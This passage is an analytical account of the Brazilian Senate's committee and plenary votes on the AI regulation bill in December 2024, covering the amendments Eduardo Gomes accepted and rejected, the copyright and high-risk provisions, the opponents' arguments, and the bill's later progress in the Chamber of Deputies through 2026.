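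However, the government lost the platform clause and most of the practical force of information integrity. Randolfe named amendments 153 and 157, which produced most of these changes, for separate votes in the plenary.

### Gomes's list of supporters

Before the vote, Gomes thanked the organisations that he said had supported his work and the published text. They included Febraban, the banks' federation; Fiesp, the federation of industries of São Paulo; and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He also included the CNI, but more cautiously, saying it had indicated "convergence" and made recommendations.

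The coalition supported the bill but wanted a stronger one. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that Paula Guedes, of the coalition's AI working group, stressed the urgency of passing the bill. Fernandes, from the same coalition, said the deal on information integrity had weakened the text and blamed pressure from Gomes's political base.

Brasil de Fato was still describing the CNI as an opponent on the eve of the postponed vote, so the CNI had changed its position considerably if it now backed the bill. "Convergence" with recommendations is weaker than endorsement. Gomes's thanks to Febraban and Fiesp are his account of their position, not their own statement. His account is plausible because banks would answer mainly to the Central Bank and manufacturers had avoided the compulsory preliminary assessment.

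### The symbolic vote

The committee met from 10:12 to 11:30 on 5 December. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) lists sixteen committee members as present besides the chair. Pontes, who had argued in June for more hearings, had permission to be absent.

Most speakers praised Gomes, but several also said they would reopen parts of the text in the plenary. Izalci Lucas thanked him for accepting ten of his amendments. Rodrigo Cunha regretted that Gomes had rejected most of his, but did not object to a vote. Marcos Rogério called the report the text that was possible in that committee and expected the plenary to change it, perhaps in ways he would dislike.

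Viana then announced a symbolic vote, so nobody had to go on record for or against the report. Just before calling it, he declared on behalf of all the committee's senators that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. Marcos Rogério had just told the meeting how hard he had worked to remove that concept from the bill. Nobody objected, and the committee approved the report. It then backed two urgency requests, from Randolfe and Carvalho, which sent the bill to the plenary.

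## The Senate vote of 10 December 2024 and the bill in the Chamber since

The bill reached the Senate plenary on 5 December 2024, minutes after the committee had passed it. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president and the bill's author, planned to hold the final vote that day. But most senators were not on the committee, and many wanted time to read the text it had approved.

The transcript, Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024), records several senators' reasons for delaying the vote. Jorge Seif, from Gomes's own party, pointed out that party leaders had changed the text that same morning. Plínio Valério thought 51 senators were too few to decide something that would affect millions of people. Dr. Hiran, who praised the bill, feared that a rushed vote would make it easier to accuse its supporters of restricting free speech. Randolfe Rodrigues replied that any senator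 could have attended the committee and that the requests for delay concealed a wish for no regulation at all. He may have been right about some senators' motives, but his reply doesn't answer Seif's objection, because Seif could not have read the morning's changes any earlier.

Pacheco proposed that senators approve the urgency requests immediately and vote on the bill the following Tuesday, 10 December. They agreed, although Eduardo Girão, of the right-wing party Novo, had his opposition recorded. He argued that the Senate's rules required them to wait until the second ordinary session after approving urgency, which would have been on Wednesday. Pacheco answered that the plenary often waived this wait by agreement, sometimes for bills Girão supported.

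### What Gomes told senators on 5 December

Gomes accepted the delay and asked his colleagues to keep up their "urgent" annoyance until Tuesday. He said both sides had arrived sufficiently irritated, which he took as a sign that both had achieved their aims. Shared irritation is a weak test of a compromise, since a text that favours one side can annoy both equally. The two sides also weren't equally annoyed. Marcos Rogério, who had negotiated for the opposition, told the same session that he was pleased with the result and that Gomes had given way on central points.

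Gomes repeated his argument from July that having no regulation is the worst regulation, but now gave a reason aimed at his own side. Without a law, he said, the matter is left to chance interpretation by any branch of government. Alessandro Vieira made the point more plainly on 10 December, saying that judges cannot refuse to decide a case, so they fill the gaps that Congress leaves, and senators then make speeches attacking them. The opposition was accusing the Supreme Court of making law, so this was probably the best reason for it to support the bill.

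Gomes also complained that people were treating the bill as a "mini" constituent assembly meant to settle all the world's problems. He estimated that 70% of the colleagues who had raised the bill with him or circulated news about it since the previous day had their facts wrong.

His figures were again unreliable. He cited 520 days of debate, though a week earlier he had cited 470. He also cited more than 80 public hearings, about three times as many as the jurists and the committee had held. He claimed more than 290 amendments, but the committee's numbering, which included his own substitute text, had stopped at 199.

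### The report on the last amendments

Before the debate on 10 December, Girão asked for one more public session, to be held the following Monday. He proposed eleven organisations as speakers, all representing business or the technology sector, including the CNI and associations of software companies, data centres and agribusiness. Pacheco refused, citing the earlier hearings and the Senate's plenary debate on AI on 11 June. Gomes said these organisations had already spoken at least five times and could speak again while the Chamber studied the bill.

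Pacheco then appointed Gomes rapporteur for the plenary, where he had to rule on amendments 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin, a senator from the centre-right party Progressistas, had withdrawn fourteen of them. Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31, sixteen of which Amin had written. Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), the transcript of the session, shows that in most cases he only referred to what the committee had decided.

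Gomes rejected amendments that would have narrowed the bill and others that would have extended it. Amendment 201 would have removed every mention of information integrity, while Humberto Costa's amendment 218 would have restored the two provisions on it that the committee had deleted. Gomes also rejected Costa's amendment 216, which would have provided for human review of automated decisions to punish or dismiss workers, again leaving labour policy to the executive. He kept human supervision and auditability as principles for every AI system, although Amin wanted to limit them to high-risk ones.

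Amin's amendment 230 would have deleted the whole chapter on people's rights. Gomes defended the chapter by saying that he had already reduced it, trimming the general rights and reserving most of the others for people affected by high-risk systems. In April, however, he had told the committee that he had preserved the rights in Pacheco's bill. He also defended the rules on impact assessments by saying that he had already relaxed them considerably for the sake of economic freedom.

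Rejecting all the amendments helped preserve the committee's agreement, which rested on many small compromises. Accepting one side's amendment would have encouraged the other side to push for its own again.

### The three requests for separate votes

Three parties had asked the plenary to vote on an amendment separately from the rest of the text. Gomes announced that they had agreed to withdraw these requests as part of the deal to postpone the vote. Carlos Portinho, the Liberal Party's leader, asked Gomes to confirm that all the parties were withdrawing theirs, and withdrew his own only after Gomes said yes.

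Portinho's request, which worried the bill's supporters most, concerned his amendment 229, one of six that sought to change or delete the copyright rules. Costa asked his conservative colleagues whether those rules would not also benefit gospel singers, country musicians and religious writers, whose audiences overlapped with their voters. Brasil de Fato reported that the singers Otto, Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena were among the artists who came to the Senate for the vote. After the request was withdrawn, the copyright section passed without a separate vote.

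The Workers' Party (PT) wanted a separate vote on amendment 243, by Rogério Carvalho and other senators. Gomes grouped it with an amendment by Damares Alves, a conservative former minister, and said both dealt with AI systems that endanger minors or involve explicit content without consent. Carvalho's amendment appears to have been another attempt to put platforms used by children on the high-risk list, after Gomes rejected his amendment 189 in committee. Carvalho had already asked Gomes in the plenary on 5 December to reconsider such a clause.

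Damares supported Carvalho's amendment and said that its backers had come under heavy pressure that day. She said they had accepted its rejection only because a separate bill on protecting children online, PL 2628/2022, was already in the Chamber. That bill became law in September 2025, so relying on it was reasonable, but the decision left the AI bill with no high-risk category for the systems that choose what children see.

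Progressistas had asked for a vote on Amin's amendment 239, which had two parts. The first would have listed systems that were *not* high-risk:

- those that perform a narrow procedural task;
- those that improve the result of work people already do without AI;
- those that detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them;
- those that prepare material for an assessment;
- those that bring greater benefits, judged by their size and probability.

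The first four closely follow exemptions in article 6 of the EU's AI Act. Those exemptions never apply to systems that profile people. The fifth goes much further, because a supplier could have used it to argue that a dangerous product was useful enough to escape the heavier duties.

The second part concerned the ANPD's role in sectors with no regulator. Amin thought this role gave one body too much power, and wanted the ANPD to consult and support other public bodies instead. Gomes answered that someone had to regulate those sectors.

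Amin did win one change. He argued that under article 84 of the Constitution only the president may propose new executive bodies, so Congress could not create the SIA itself. Gomes therefore reworded article 44 to say that the executive "is authorised" to establish the SIA. This reduced the risk of a legal challenge but made enforcement less certain, because a president who disliked the SIA could decline to establish it.

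Amin then asked Gomes to add some of his other proposals as suggestions to the government. Gomes replied that his staff had noted them and he accepted them. But the only change announced when the bill came to a vote was the one to article 44. Amin withdrew his request anyway, saying he would wait to hear which of his suggestions Gomes could use.

### The vote and its opponents

Senator Weverton, who was chairing the session by then, closed the debate and called a symbolic vote while several senators were still waiting to speak. The bill passed, and he announced three votes against it, from Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão, Bolsonaro's former vice-president. Congresso em Foco reported the same three names. After the vote, Magno Malta, from Gomes's party, asked for his opposition to be recorded, so the Senate's official file lists four opponents.

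Mourão and Cleitinho did not speak in the debate before the vote. Girão gave his reasons at length, saying that experts considered the framework one of the most backward in the world, that its bureaucracy would send investment abroad, and that a vague definition of high risk could allow the government to interfere with online content. He also said that the bill prohibited the mining of public data.

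Some of this was out of date or exaggerated. The committee had already removed risks to free expression and information integrity from the grounds for adding high-risk uses. The bill gave copyright holders a right to refuse data mining, with exceptions, rather than banning it in general. Girão's complaint about procedure was stronger, because senators had not seen a final text and Gomes was still changing it, and promising Amin further changes, during the debate.

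Malta's objection was narrower. He praised parts of the bill but feared the SIA because he thought Brazil's existing agencies did not do the supervision they were created for.

Some supporters were also mistaken about the bill's contents. Eliziane Gama praised it for guaranteeing human review where automated systems affected workers' rights, although Gomes had rejected that guarantee earlier in the session. Costa regretted the omission, along with the absence of social networks from the high-risk list, but voted for the bill because he considered it the best text the Senate could produce at that moment.

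Marcos Pontes set out his doubts only after the bill had passed. He welcomed it but warned that fixed rules would soon be obsolete and that classifying too many uses as high-risk would hurt start-ups more than large companies. He also feared conflicts between the central authority and agencies such as Anatel and Anvisa. On copyright, he suggested letting each author choose whether to offer a work for training for free or charge for it.

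### How Gomes defended the compromise

Gomes told the plenary that the bill belonged neither to the left nor to the right but to humanity. He thanked Flávio Bolsonaro and other opposition leaders as well as Lula's ministers Fernando Haddad, Alexandre Padilha and Ricardo Lewandowski, which is better evidence of the bill's broad support than the slogan. He also thanked Laura Schertel Mendes, who had been rapporteur for the jurists, and Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, for helping with the report. Bioni's help makes Data Privacy Brasil's public support for the November text less independent than it might have appeared.

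Gomes said artists were the most visible beneficiaries of the bill's copyright section, but that lawyers, doctors and academics also live by what they create, and that anyone who makes money from their material should respect their rights. This was a useful answer to senators who saw the section as a favour to celebrities. Still, the payment rules would most help those who could show that a company had used their work, which is probably easier for a record label than for a doctor.

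Gomes admitted that the text was incomplete. He said that critics called the process hasty, but that legislation always arrives after people need it. Congress would have to find a faster way to legislate on technology, he said, though he did not propose one. He hoped to win over the "three or four" opponents before the bill returned to the Senate, and said the work of persuading them would begin the next day.

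Gomes had also used the bill's expected return to the Senate to justify withdrawing the separate votes. He argued that nothing would be lost because the Chamber could improve the bill and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. He promised more than the procedure allows, since senators will vote only on the deputies' changes. If the Chamber left the copyright section alone, for example, Portinho would not get another chance to amend it.

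### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. Gomes had expected the bill to return to the Senate in the first half of that year, but it did not.

Senators had left the deputies with demands that were hard to reconcile. Izalci Lucas feared that developers might have to pay copyright holders retroactively, which he said would make databases difficult to update. Pontes wanted a more precise definition of risk, and Costa wanted stronger protection for workers. Paula Guedes, of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that the Senate's text guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber should address further issues.

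Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy from Paraíba, became the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta gave as reasons Ribeiro's unfinished report, other business blocking the agenda, and the need for talks with the Senate. The agenda problem was temporary, since overdue urgent measures stop blocking other bills once deputies have voted on them.

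The talks with the Senate mattered more. Senators will have the last word on any changes, so a Chamber text agreed without them might achieve little. Agreeing in advance would settle the disputed points before either house voted, but it would also move much of the bargaining out of public sessions, where senators had to explain some of their concessions in 2024.

In October 2026 the bill was still before the deputies, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Ribeiro's task had come to resemble the one Gomes took on in 2023, combining Pacheco's bill with competing ones, but Ribeiro also had to produce a text the Senate would accept.
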